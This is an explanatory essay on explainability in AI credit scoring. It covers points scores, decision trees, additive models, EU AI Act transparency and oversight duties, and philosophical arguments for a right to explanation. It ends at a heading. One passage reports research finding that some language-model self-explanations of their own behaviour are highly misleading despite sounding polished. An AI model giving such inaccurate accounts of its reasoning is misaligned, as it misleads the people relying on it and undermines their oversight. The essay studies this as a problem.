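# Explainability as a condition for human-centred AI, and what explanations give decision-makers

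## Predictions, explanations and the people who use them

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a given output. It matters most for predictive systems, which estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, to guide a decision about them. Policy documents and laws make explainability a condition of human-centred AI ("human-centric" in EU texts), meaning AI that people build and govern so that it serves them and stays under their authority. This condition rests on the assumption that an explanation lets someone understand a prediction, catch it when it is wrong and challenge it.

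Official bodies define explainability differently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares several definitions. US banking agencies define it as how an AI system turns inputs into outputs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks that people affected by an outcome be able to understand how it came about. A technical document that only engineers can read could meet the first definition but not the second.

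### From past cases to a decision

A hypothetical loan applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €15,000, has one late payment on her record and has been in her job for one year. The lender refuses her because its model estimates her risk of default (failing to repay) at above 20%, the lender's limit for all applicants.

A predictive model is a formula or procedure that turns facts about a case, called features, into an estimate. The four features in this lender's model are income, debt, late payments and time in the job. Developers train such a model on past cases with known outcomes. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within twelve months. Without any features, the lender's best estimate of risk would be 15.2% for every applicant. Features allow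 a model to give some applicants a higher estimate and others a lower one.

Lenders commonly predict a borrower's risk of default with logistic regression because people can interpret it, according to *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Few-Shot Credit Risk Assessment* (2025). The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results with a constant to get a total, y. It converts y into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)), so a total of 0 gives a risk of 50% and a total of about −1.39 gives 20%. During training, a computer tries a set of weights on past borrowers, measures how far the predicted risks are from what happened, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The error is measured by a loss function, which for logistic regression is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A borrower who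 defaulted adds 0.22 to the loss if the model put the risk at 80%, and 2.30 if it put the risk at 10%, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

A finished model can be very small. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, trained one on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Of the features on offer, their procedure kept five and gave each a whole number of points:

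| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Any earlier payment at least 30 days late | +9 |
| Share of card and other revolving credit limits in use | 10 × the share, up to 15 |
| Eight or more open loans and credit lines | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |

A 40-year-old with nine credit lines, no mortgage and no late payments, who uses half of the available credit, scores 6 points. Any total up to 9 corresponds to a predicted risk of 2.8%. One late payment in the past would raise the total to 15 and the predicted risk to 26.8%.

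If the model is well calibrated, about 27 of every 100 borrowers with that second score will default and the other 73 will not. A lender can therefore apply the model and its own rule correctly and still refuse one of these borrowers who would have repaid. This makes it hard to say that any single prediction was wrong.

The lender's decision depends on both the predicted risk and the decision threshold, the level of risk at which the lender's answer changes. Chi and Birbil treat this threshold as the lender's own preference about risk. Someone with 12 points on their scorecard has a predicted risk of 14.0%, which is too high for a lender with a 10% threshold and acceptable to one with a 20% threshold. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because different people may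 have to answer for each.

The choice of threshold also implies how much weight each kind of mistake carries. In the measure that Chi and Birbil use, refusing a borrower who would have repaid counts p / (1 − p) times as much as refusing one who would have defaulted, where p is the threshold. At a threshold of 20% that ratio is one quarter, so the lender is in effect willing to lose four good borrowers to avoid one default. At 10% it is willing to lose nine. The applicant was therefore refused because of both her predicted risk and the threshold, and examining the model cannot explain the threshold, because the lender chose it.

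### Black boxes and two ways round them

Anyone can check the five-line scorecard by hand. A black box is a model that gets from features to prediction in a way a person cannot follow. A model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, as Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

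Darapaneni and colleagues give an example of the first kind, a bank whose credit model consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the applicant, such as whether her income is below €35,000, and then adjusts her score slightly. A person could follow any one of the trees, but not the sum of several hundred. Neural networks are even harder to follow because they pass the features through layers of calculation with thousands or more interacting parameters. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts consult on bail and parole.

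Publishing the formula would make a secret scorecard transparent, but it would do little to help someone understand a model made of hundreds of decision trees. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) goes further and argues that even the source code and all the weights would give an ordinary borrower nothing to act on.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's prediction, produced afterwards by a separate method.

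Neither definition draws a perfectly sharp line. Rudin describes a spectrum of interpretability and says no single definition could suit every field, and Górski notes that even logistic regression takes some expertise to read. The terms are also easy to confuse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding how a model works inside and "explainability" for being able to say why it gave an output, while the US standards agency NIST uses the two words roughly the other way round.

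Alcarva trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a neural network on the same applications, so a developer using these data does not have to build a black box. People disagree about whether anyone should choose the complex models for decisions like this one and explain them afterwards.

A chatbot's written reasons are another kind of explanation. Lenders already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, alongside scoring models. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes systems that summarise a borrower's documents and draft the credit memo, sometimes within the same product that does the scoring. A loan officer who asks such a system why it rated an applicant a high risk will get a fluent answer, but no separate method has examined the model to produce it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the reasons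 come from the same process as the prediction and are produced without special access to how the prediction came about.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour made its behaviour on related inputs easier to predict, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5 and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, and how polished an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is one of them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting made explanations more like what humans would say but less faithful to what the model had done.

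### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour across all cases. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), global explanations include a ranking of features by overall importance, the model's accuracy and a description of its training data. Local explanations include the weight of each feature in the prediction, similar past cases, and the changes that would have led to a different prediction.

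A global explanation and an explanation of a single decision can rank features differently even when both are correct. On Chi and Birbil's scorecard, credit use can contribute up to 15 points, more than anything else, so a global explanation would put it first. But a borrower under 52 who uses a tenth of the available credit, once paid late and matches no other line on the scorecard has 10 points, 9 of them for the late payment. A lender with a 10% threshold would turn this person down almost entirely because of the late payment, which comes second in the global ranking. Górski warns that letters to customers can confuse the two in the same way, since income may carry half the weight in general while credit history decides a particular case.

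Most people who work with these systems seem to need both local and global explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which participants asked for both. They wanted the global explanations to cover a model's biases and limits, and saw value in using local explanations of particular cases to illustrate them.

### Explaining a prediction and justifying a decision

When the applicant asks why the lender refused her, she may be asking how the system arrived at its prediction or why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports this distinction. An answer to the first question is an explanation, and an answer to the second is a justification. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

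So a lender can justify a refusal without explaining it accurately. Suppose the model raised the applicant's risk mainly because she has been in her job for only a year, but the refusal letter cites her late payment. The letter may justify the refusal under the lender's policy, but it misdescribes how the decision was made, and she would waste her effort by disputing the late payment. An accurate explanation can also fail to justify a refusal. Górski imagines an explanation that attributes 40% of a refusal to the applicant being 55 years old. If that is accurate, it explains the refusal well and gives the applicant an argument against it.

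Legal writers differ on how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which must also include an argument that the decision was right and just. Górski separates the two more sharply and holds that consumers need the justification. Górski argues that people expect a judge to give the facts, the rules and the reasoning that connects them, not to report firing neurons or a wandering mind. A bank should not be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit score, just as a judge cannot justify a ruling simply by saying that an expert witness decided it.

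The comparison works up to a point. A judge who writes out the reasons also makes the decision, and can change it if writing them out shows that they are weak. A loan officer who writes a justification for a model's score may not know whether the stated grounds affected the score. Without an accurate explanation of the score, the justification could be a pretext that the officer believes. This is a reason to prefer the first view, that a justification must contain an explanation.

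Rudin stresses that explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world. If a late payment raises predicted risk, that reflects a pattern in past records and does not show that late payments cause defaults.

### Who asks, and what for

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort the people who want explanations into four groups by what they are trying to do. Applied to the refused loan, the groups look like this:

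| Audience | Purpose | A typical question | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults and improve the model | Does time in the job move predictions in a sensible direction? | Whole model |
| Auditor | Check fairness, robustness and compliance | Does the model rate some groups as riskier than their repayment record warrants? | Whole model |
| Decision-maker (here the loan officer) | Decide whether to rely on the prediction | Does this risk fit what I know about her? | One prediction |
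| Affected person (here the applicant) | Understand the decision, contest it or get a different one | Why me, and what could I change? | One prediction |

The groups differ as much in what they already know as in what they want. In Dhar and colleagues' scheme, the developer understands the technology but not lending, the loan officer understands lending but not the technology, and the applicant typically understands neither. An explanation written for one group can therefore be useless to another. In one case, researchers gave lawyers legal texts in which an explanation method had highlighted the passages that mattered most to the model. Górski reports that the lawyers were unsure what to make of these texts because they were used to facts, evidence and argument.

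The purposes of explanations can also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that auditors may require formal and complete documentation, which may be at odds with the simplicity that end users look for and the efficiency that developers care about. Loan officers and applicants also have different interests. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes decision-makers as a buffer between the AI and the people it affects, but adds that those who process loan applications have a relatively weak legal duty to act in the applicant's interest. An applicant therefore cannot count on the loan officer to look for mistakes on her behalf, which is one reason to give her an explanation of her own. In some places, the law entitles her to one.

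She could use it to contest the decision or to seek recourse. Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong to have it reversed, for instance because the late payment was the bank's own error. Recourse means changing her circumstances so that the next decision goes the other way, for instance by paying off part of the €15,000. For a layperson like her, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a plain statement of how much lower her debt would have had to be. That would help with recourse, but it would not tell her whether the late payment on her record was an error.

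The four groups are roles, and one person can hold several. A developer who joins an audit of the model has an auditor's questions during the audit, and according to the interviews behind the *Scoresheet*, the boundaries between groups often blur in practice. Other lists are longer. Ma adds the managers responsible for the system as a business, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* adds the lawyers who may have to argue about it in court.

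## Why explainability is made a condition of human-centred AI

### From ethical principle to legal duty

In the European Union, the explainability requirement began as an ethical principle. In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) described human-centric AI as AI developed and used to increase human well-being, with human values always "the primary consideration". The draft listed five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability. Medical ethics has long used the first four, and the draft added explicability for AI.

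The group received more than 500 comments before presenting the final version in April 2019, and the Commission published it as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Explicability remained one of four principles because, the experts reasoned, people cannot properly contest a decision they know nothing about. They also accepted that there are some black boxes nobody can explain. For those, they allowed substitutes such as good records, outside audits and openness about what the system can do.

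The Guidelines turn the principles into seven requirements, one of which is transparency. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, divides transparency into three parts. Traceability means documenting the data, the algorithm and the decisions so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability covers both how the system works technically and the human choices around it, such as where to use it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Explainability would let the refused loan applicant learn now that a late payment counted against her. If the late payment was a clerical error, traceability would let the lender discover this a year later.

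The Commission endorsed the seven requirements in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where it called AI "a tool that has to serve people". The Commission asked for explanations of algorithmic decisions "to the extent possible", adapted to the people involved. It also wanted organisations to explain why they had deployed a system and how far it shapes their decisions. Those explanations would cover choices made outside the model, such as the lender's 20% limit.

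The Commission also had a commercial motive, because it expected ethical AI to win public acceptance and give European companies a competitive advantage. An explanation can win acceptance without being accurate, so this motive is not a reason to prefer accurate explanations to merely convincing ones.

The OECD adopted a similar principle in 2019. Under the current wording of *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who build and run AI systems should give plain information about the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful", so that the people affected can understand it. They should also give people harmed by a system the information they need to "challenge its output". The principle does not limit this second request to what is feasible and useful, although the OECD's commentary limits the factors and logic to what is practicable.

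In the same commentary, the OECD acknowledges that explainability has drawbacks. A model reduced to the few variables a person can follow may predict less well in a complex problem. Explanations can also endanger privacy or security, and the expense falls hardest on small firms. The OECD therefore leaves the form of explanation open. An organisation might name the main factors in a decision or explain why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes.

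The Guidelines and the OECD principle are not binding, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 is. Its *Recital 27* describes the seven requirements as non-binding principles and links transparency to "appropriate traceability and explainability". The binding rules apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's credit. According to *Recital 72*, these rules respond to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. The Future of Life Institute reproduces both recitals.

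*Article 13*, in the European Commission's published text, requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the lender. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger people's rights. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider might read those words as allowing a system without that ability, though the general duty to make its output interpretable would still apply.

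*Article 14*, also in the Commission's text, concerns the people who oversee the system in use. The provider must deliver the system so that they can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces), "correctly interpret" its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act adds a stronger safeguard for remote biometric identification, but not for loan decisions. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

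Both articles serve the deployer and its staff. CERRE's *AI Explainability 3 Pager* (2022), a briefing from a Brussels think tank, found that the Act as first proposed covered global explanation, which describes a system as a whole, well but left out the explanation of single results. The adopted Article 13 goes slightly further towards explaining single results through the items it requires "where applicable". The applicant's own claim to an explanation comes from Article 86 and data protection law.

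### When the high-risk duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to anyone. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It gave as its reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

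| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The National Law Review places credit assessment in the 2027 group, so that date governs the loan example.

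Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. A private lender could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that its provider first sold in 2027, and neither article would apply to it as long as the design stayed the same.

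The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but it may narrow where they apply. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including the requirements of Articles 13 and 14. The amendment also softens a general duty on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a specific level. This matters for Article 14 because an explanation is of little use to an overseer who lacks the background to understand it.

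### Four claims behind the requirement

The practical case for explainability rests on four claims, each of which evidence could show to be false.

| Claim | Policy wording that depends on it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the explanation is true to the model | OECD: "logic that led to the prediction" | Changing the feature that the explanation names leaves the prediction as it was |
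| Understanding: people understand the model through the explanation | Article 14: "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | People who have seen explanations predict the model's output no better than people who have not |
| Better decisions: people who understand the model decide better and correct its errors | Article 14: "disregard, override or reverse" | Decision-makers follow wrong predictions just as often with explanations as without |
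| Challenge: affected people can contest decisions | OECD: "challenge its output" | People with good grounds for a challenge cannot find them in the explanation |

One borrower on Chi and Birbil's scorecard has 15 points, 9 of them for a late payment, and a predicted risk of 26.8%. A lender with a 10% risk threshold would refuse the loan. Suppose the bank recorded the late payment by mistake. The correct total would then be 6 points, with a risk of 2.8%, so the lender should have accepted.

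A faithful explanation would show the loan officer that the late payment contributed 9 points, and the officer could check that entry. An unfaithful one that pointed to the borrower's credit use would send the officer to the wrong part of the file. The officer must also understand what the points mean. An officer who mistook the 9 points for nine percentage points would expect correcting the entry to lower the risk only to about 18%, and would refuse the loan again. Even an officer who reads the explanation correctly may trust the score and never open the file. The borrower could then contest the refusal with a bank statement, but only if they learn that the late payment mattered and someone at the lender is willing to look at the statement.

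An explanation can be faithful and well understood without improving the decision. Even if the late payment is real, most borrowers with this score will repay, and knowing how the points add up does not help the officer tell which ones. To do better than the model, the officer needs information the model lacks, such as that the record contains an error or that the borrower has a new job. An explanation helps by showing where that information would matter.

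A bad explanation can also lead to a good decision. An officer who reopens the file to check the borrower's credit use may come across the false late payment by chance. Telling officers to reopen every refused file would have worked just as well and cost less than building an explanation method. So when decisions made with explanations are better than decisions made with the prediction alone, the improvement may come from the second look at the file rather than from the explanations.

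Explanations may help affected people challenge decisions even if they do not help decision-makers. A borrower knows whether a payment was late and the loan officer does not, so the borrower may find an error that even a careful officer would miss. Evidence that explanations fail to improve professionals' decisions therefore does not settle whether affected people should receive them.

### Reasons as something owed

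Some philosophers think that institutions owe people reasons even when the reasons do not improve any decision. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues for this in *The Right to Explanation*, focusing on institutions that have power over people and that people cannot easily avoid. She argues that everyone within such institutions has an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to decision-makers and to act on them within the institution's rules. This includes planning ahead with the rules in mind and holding decision-makers to account afterwards. People can do neither unless they know which rules the institution applies, why it has those rules, and how they led to the decision.

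On this view, the lender owes the applicant an explanation even if its refusal was correct and even if explanations never make its loan officers more accurate. The argument requires the explanation to be faithful and understandable, because applicants cannot use a false or unreadable reason to advocate for themselves. It also considers the burden on others, since an interest creates a right only if protecting it does not demand too much of them.

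A stricter version of the argument appeals to respect. On this view, refusing someone without giving reasons treats her as a thing to be sorted rather than a person who can judge those reasons. This would hold even for an applicant who could change nothing and had no error to report. This version comes closest to a duty that exists whatever its effects. Experiments on decision-making could not refute it, but they could show that a particular kind of explanation fails to fulfil the duty, for instance because it misstates why the lender refused.

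Whether such a duty covers private lending depends partly on how easily applicants can go elsewhere. A bank has less power over an applicant who can turn to another bank than a benefits office has over a claimant. But if every bank in the country relies on the same credit record, a late payment recorded in error will count against her at all of them, and she has no more choice than the claimant.

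The duty may also conflict with other people's interests. In an invented example, a black box wrongly refuses five of every hundred loan applicants, while the best model a person can follow wrongly refuses seven. Choosing the second model gives all hundred a reason but wrongly denies two more of them a loan. Those two could say that the lender owed them a correct decision before it owed anyone an explanation. This conflict seldom arises if the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model is usually close to zero, which is an empirical question.

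### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies mood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) uses such cases to argue that medicine is right to value tested results above explanations. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, and some treatments backed by a persuasive theory proved useless or harmful once researchers tested them. If trials justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown, careful tests can justify using a model that nobody can explain, provided doctors use it only for the task and the kind of patient that the tests covered.

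London argues that good decisions do not require explanations to be faithful or understandable, so he does not need to deny that they can be both. EU policy is already partly consistent with his view. In its 2019 communication, the Commission said that the less people can oversee a system, the more extensively it needs to be tested, and Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy that users can expect.

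The argument applies less well to lending than to medicine. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease. A lender learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. It therefore cannot directly measure the model's accuracy on refused applicants, who are the most likely to complain, unless it accepts some high-risk applicants as an experiment. Tests also measure average performance, so a model can be well calibrated across thousands of borrowers and still be badly wrong about one whose record contains a false entry. The model's overall accuracy gives nobody a reason to check that borrower's record.

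The drug comparison also barely addresses the claim about challenge. A patient for whom aspirin does not work has no decision to appeal, whereas the applicant has been judged unfavourably, partly from records she may be able to correct. London's case is therefore strongest where outcomes become known and the input is hard to get wrong, as with a scan of the patient in the room, and weakest where outcomes stay hidden and the input comes from files kept by other people.

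### Whether the same standard applies to people

People give sincere reasons for their decisions but are sometimes mistaken about them. A loan officer, for example, may not know what drove the decision to refuse an applicant. Lenders, courts and hospitals accept such reasons every day, so demanding a faithful account from a model can look like a double standard. Górski makes a similar point with the example of a judge, whom nobody asks to report which neurons fired.

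This objection is that explanations may not need to be faithful to bring the practical benefits. People successfully appeal against human decisions on the basis of the stated reasons, without anyone first checking that those reasons match the judge's actual thought process. If contesting human decisions works without faithfulness, perhaps contesting AI decisions can too.

Stated reasons work in court because they commit the judge. An appeal court can overturn a ruling whose reasons are bad, whatever the judge's private motives, and parties in later cases can ask for the same treatment. A reason attached to a model's score commits nobody unless the lender agrees to stand by it. If a refusal letter cites a late payment and the applicant proves there was none, the lender must be willing to reverse the refusal even if the model still rates her a high risk. With such a rule, the stated reason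 could be somewhat less faithful to how the model produced the score. Without the rule, an applicant who disproves an unfaithful reason has no remedy.

Models differ from people in two further ways that support asking more of them. A lender can run its model again without the late payment and see how the score changes, but it cannot have a loan officer repeat a decision under the same conditions. One model may also score every applicant the lender has, so a single fault affects far more people than one officer's prejudice would. The objection does show that it is unreasonable to require a complete account of a model's inner workings before allowing its use, because no human decision-maker could meet that demand, but it gives no reason to skip the checks that are possible.

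It also raises a difficulty for human oversight. Article 14 of the Act protects the overseer's power to set aside the model's output, but the overseer's reasons for doing so can be as obscure as anyone else's. For example, an officer might override a good prediction because of a dislike they have not examined.

### Whether explanations reassure without informing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raise a different worry in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. One of their examples is the heat map, a post-hoc explanation that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. On a chest X-ray, the map may highlight a patch of lung, but it does not show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, such as a quirk of the image. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume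 that the model relied on the same signs a doctor would have.

Such a map may be faithful as far as it goes and still leave the doctor believing something false about the model. The objection therefore weakens the claim that explanations improve understanding. It is a stronger objection to the claim that they improve decisions, because a doctor who feels that a prediction has been explained may check it less carefully than one who received only a number. If so, a poor explanation is worse than none and increases the overreliance that overseers are meant to guard against under Article 14. Experiments on whether people behave this way give results that vary with the task and the explanation.

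The three researchers conclude that thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, is a more direct way to reach the goals people set for explanations. They advise against requiring explainability for AI in clinical use. They do think explanations can be useful to developers and auditors, who look at many cases and can find patterns that a single heat map would not reveal.

Ghassemi and her colleagues give advice similar to London's, but for different reasons. London holds that a good explanation is often unnecessary, while they hold that the available ones are not good enough for individual decisions. Better methods could answer their objection but not his. Their paper dates from 2021, before chatbots began to explain themselves in fluent prose. The worry still applies, since Mayne and colleagues found that some of these self-explanations are also highly misleading.

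For lawmakers, the objection concerns how rules are worded. A rule that requires an explanation encourages organisations to supply whatever is easiest to produce, and a heat map or a fluent paragraph would comply. Article 13 avoids part of this problem because it requires a result, namely that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify how to measure that result, and the standards that might have done so are among those whose lateness delayed the law.

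The objection is weaker against a model that people can read directly. The points on the five-line scorecard are the model, so no separate explanation could misdescribe it, and there is no patch of lung to interpret. A loan officer could still trust the scorecard too much, but not because they misunderstood what it counted.

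## Choosing between an interpretable model and an explained black box

An organisation that needs reasons for its predictions can train a model that people can read, or train a black box and add a post-hoc method to explain them. It has to choose before starting any work on explanations, because a readable model provides its own explanations.

### What "interpretable" means

Researchers were using the word "interpretability" loosely when Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation can be explained in plain words. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, training a linear model provably leads to a single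 solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A logistic regression on 400 well-named features is decomposable, but it has too many features for a person to simulate. A formula with three anonymised inputs is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because the person calculating it can't tell what the inputs represent.

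Simulating a whole model can also be much harder than simulating one prediction. A decision tree with 1,000 endpoints may need only about ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant. An applicant can check her own ten answers, but an auditor who wants to understand the whole tree must read all 1,000 endpoints.

Lipton treats post-hoc explanation as a separate kind of interpretability, attractive because it leaves the black box and its accuracy unchanged. Rudin and many later researchers call only readable models interpretable, and describe a black box with a post-hoc method as "explained" or "explainable".

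Not all standards bodies follow this usage. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses "explainability" for how a system works and "interpretability" for what its output means given the system's purpose. Under NIST's definition, a supplier could therefore fulfil a contract for an "interpretable" system with a black box that comes with a clear explanation of what its output means. A buyer who wants a readable model should specify in the contract what form the model must take.

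### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that policymakers should not accept a black box for a high-stakes decision, such as whether to grant bail, unless someone has seriously tried to build an interpretable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing online adverts, where a single mistake does little harm.

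Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful to it. If the explanation reproduced the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation as the model and would not need the black box. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, the user cannot tell whether the case at hand belongs to the other 10%.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions while naming the wrong features. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model with race as a feature to COMPAS scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a score that never used race could still produce the pattern they found.

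The argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to explanations that are themselves models of the black box. "With €12,000 of debt you would have been accepted" is a claim about one run of the model, and the lender can confirm it by running the model again with that figure. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, that they do not help a decision-maker who knows something the database lacks. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges must take that into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. If the scoring system were published, judges could see what it leaves out.

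She also points to clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a score with three entries. This is a reason to use fewer features, but it applies equally to a neural network and a readable formula.

### Points scores

Criminologists and doctors have built points scores by hand since at least 1928. Suppose the lender uses a score with three lines and converts the total into a risk of default with the formula risk = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − score)).

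| Fact about the applicant | Points | Now (debt €15,000) | With debt of €12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each late payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Debt above 40% of income | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Under two years in the job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 |
| Risk of default | | 50% | 12% |

The applicant earns €30,000, so her debt is 50% of her income and she scores 4. The lender refuses her because 50% is above its 20% limit. If she paid her debt down to €12,000, exactly 40% of her income, she would score 2 and get the loan.

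The table also shows that she would need both to have the late payment removed from her record and to spend another year in the job. Either change alone would not be enough, because a score of 3 means a risk of 27%. With a debt of €12,001, she would still have a risk of 50%. A small difference in debt should not matter that much, and sudden jumps like this are a drawback of keeping the score short.

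A computer fits such a score by searching for the whole-number points that minimise the average logistic loss on past cases plus a penalty, λ, for every feature that gets any points. A larger λ gives a shorter score. In Rudin's version the points run from −10 to 10, so 20 candidate features allow about 3 × 10²⁶ different scores, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM, an algorithm Rudin helped develop, approximates the loss with flat pieces that are easier to handle. When the best solution contains fractional points, the algorithm splits the search in two, and when the points are whole, it refines the approximation. For a moderate number of features, it finds the best score, or one close to it, within minutes. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker, but Rudin reports that it tends to give less accurate scores.

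### Short trees and rule lists

The classic way to fit a decision tree is greedy. The computer tries every yes-or-no question, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from repayers, and repeats this within each group. It then removes questions that add little. Because the procedure never reconsiders an early question, it can end up with 200 questions when 5 would predict just as well.

Newer methods search for the best tree as a whole. They minimise the share of past cases that the tree gets wrong plus λ times its number of endpoints. With λ at 0.01, the tree gains another endpoint only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS, another algorithm from Rudin's group, does the same for rule lists, chains of if-then rules.

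A short tree could make exactly the same decisions as the lender's points score:

- If debt is above 40% of income, refuse anyone with a late payment. Refuse the others if they have been in the job for under two years.
- If debt is 40% of income or less, refuse anyone with three or more late payments, and anyone with two who has been in the job for under two years.

This tree refuses the applicant because she has high debt and a late payment, without checking her time in the job. She might conclude that having the late payment removed would get her the loan, but the tree would then check her time in the job and refuse her anyway. The points score shows her both problems. So two readable models that make identical decisions can give an applicant different reasons.

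### Additive models

An additive model replaces points with curves. It calculates

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments) + f₄(time in the job)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that people can inspect on a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. It builds a tiny decision tree on one feature to correct some of the current errors, then does the same for the next, cycling repeatedly through all the features. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees. The procedure then repeats on random resamples of the data and averages the results, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in the data.

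Some features matter only in combination, as when high debt is dangerous mainly for people in new jobs. Developers can add terms that depend on two features and display each term as a heat map. The computer first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few.

No single type of interpretable model is always best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would perform best, so a lender has to try several. Methods that search for the sparsest model took much longer to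 train.

### The asthma rule

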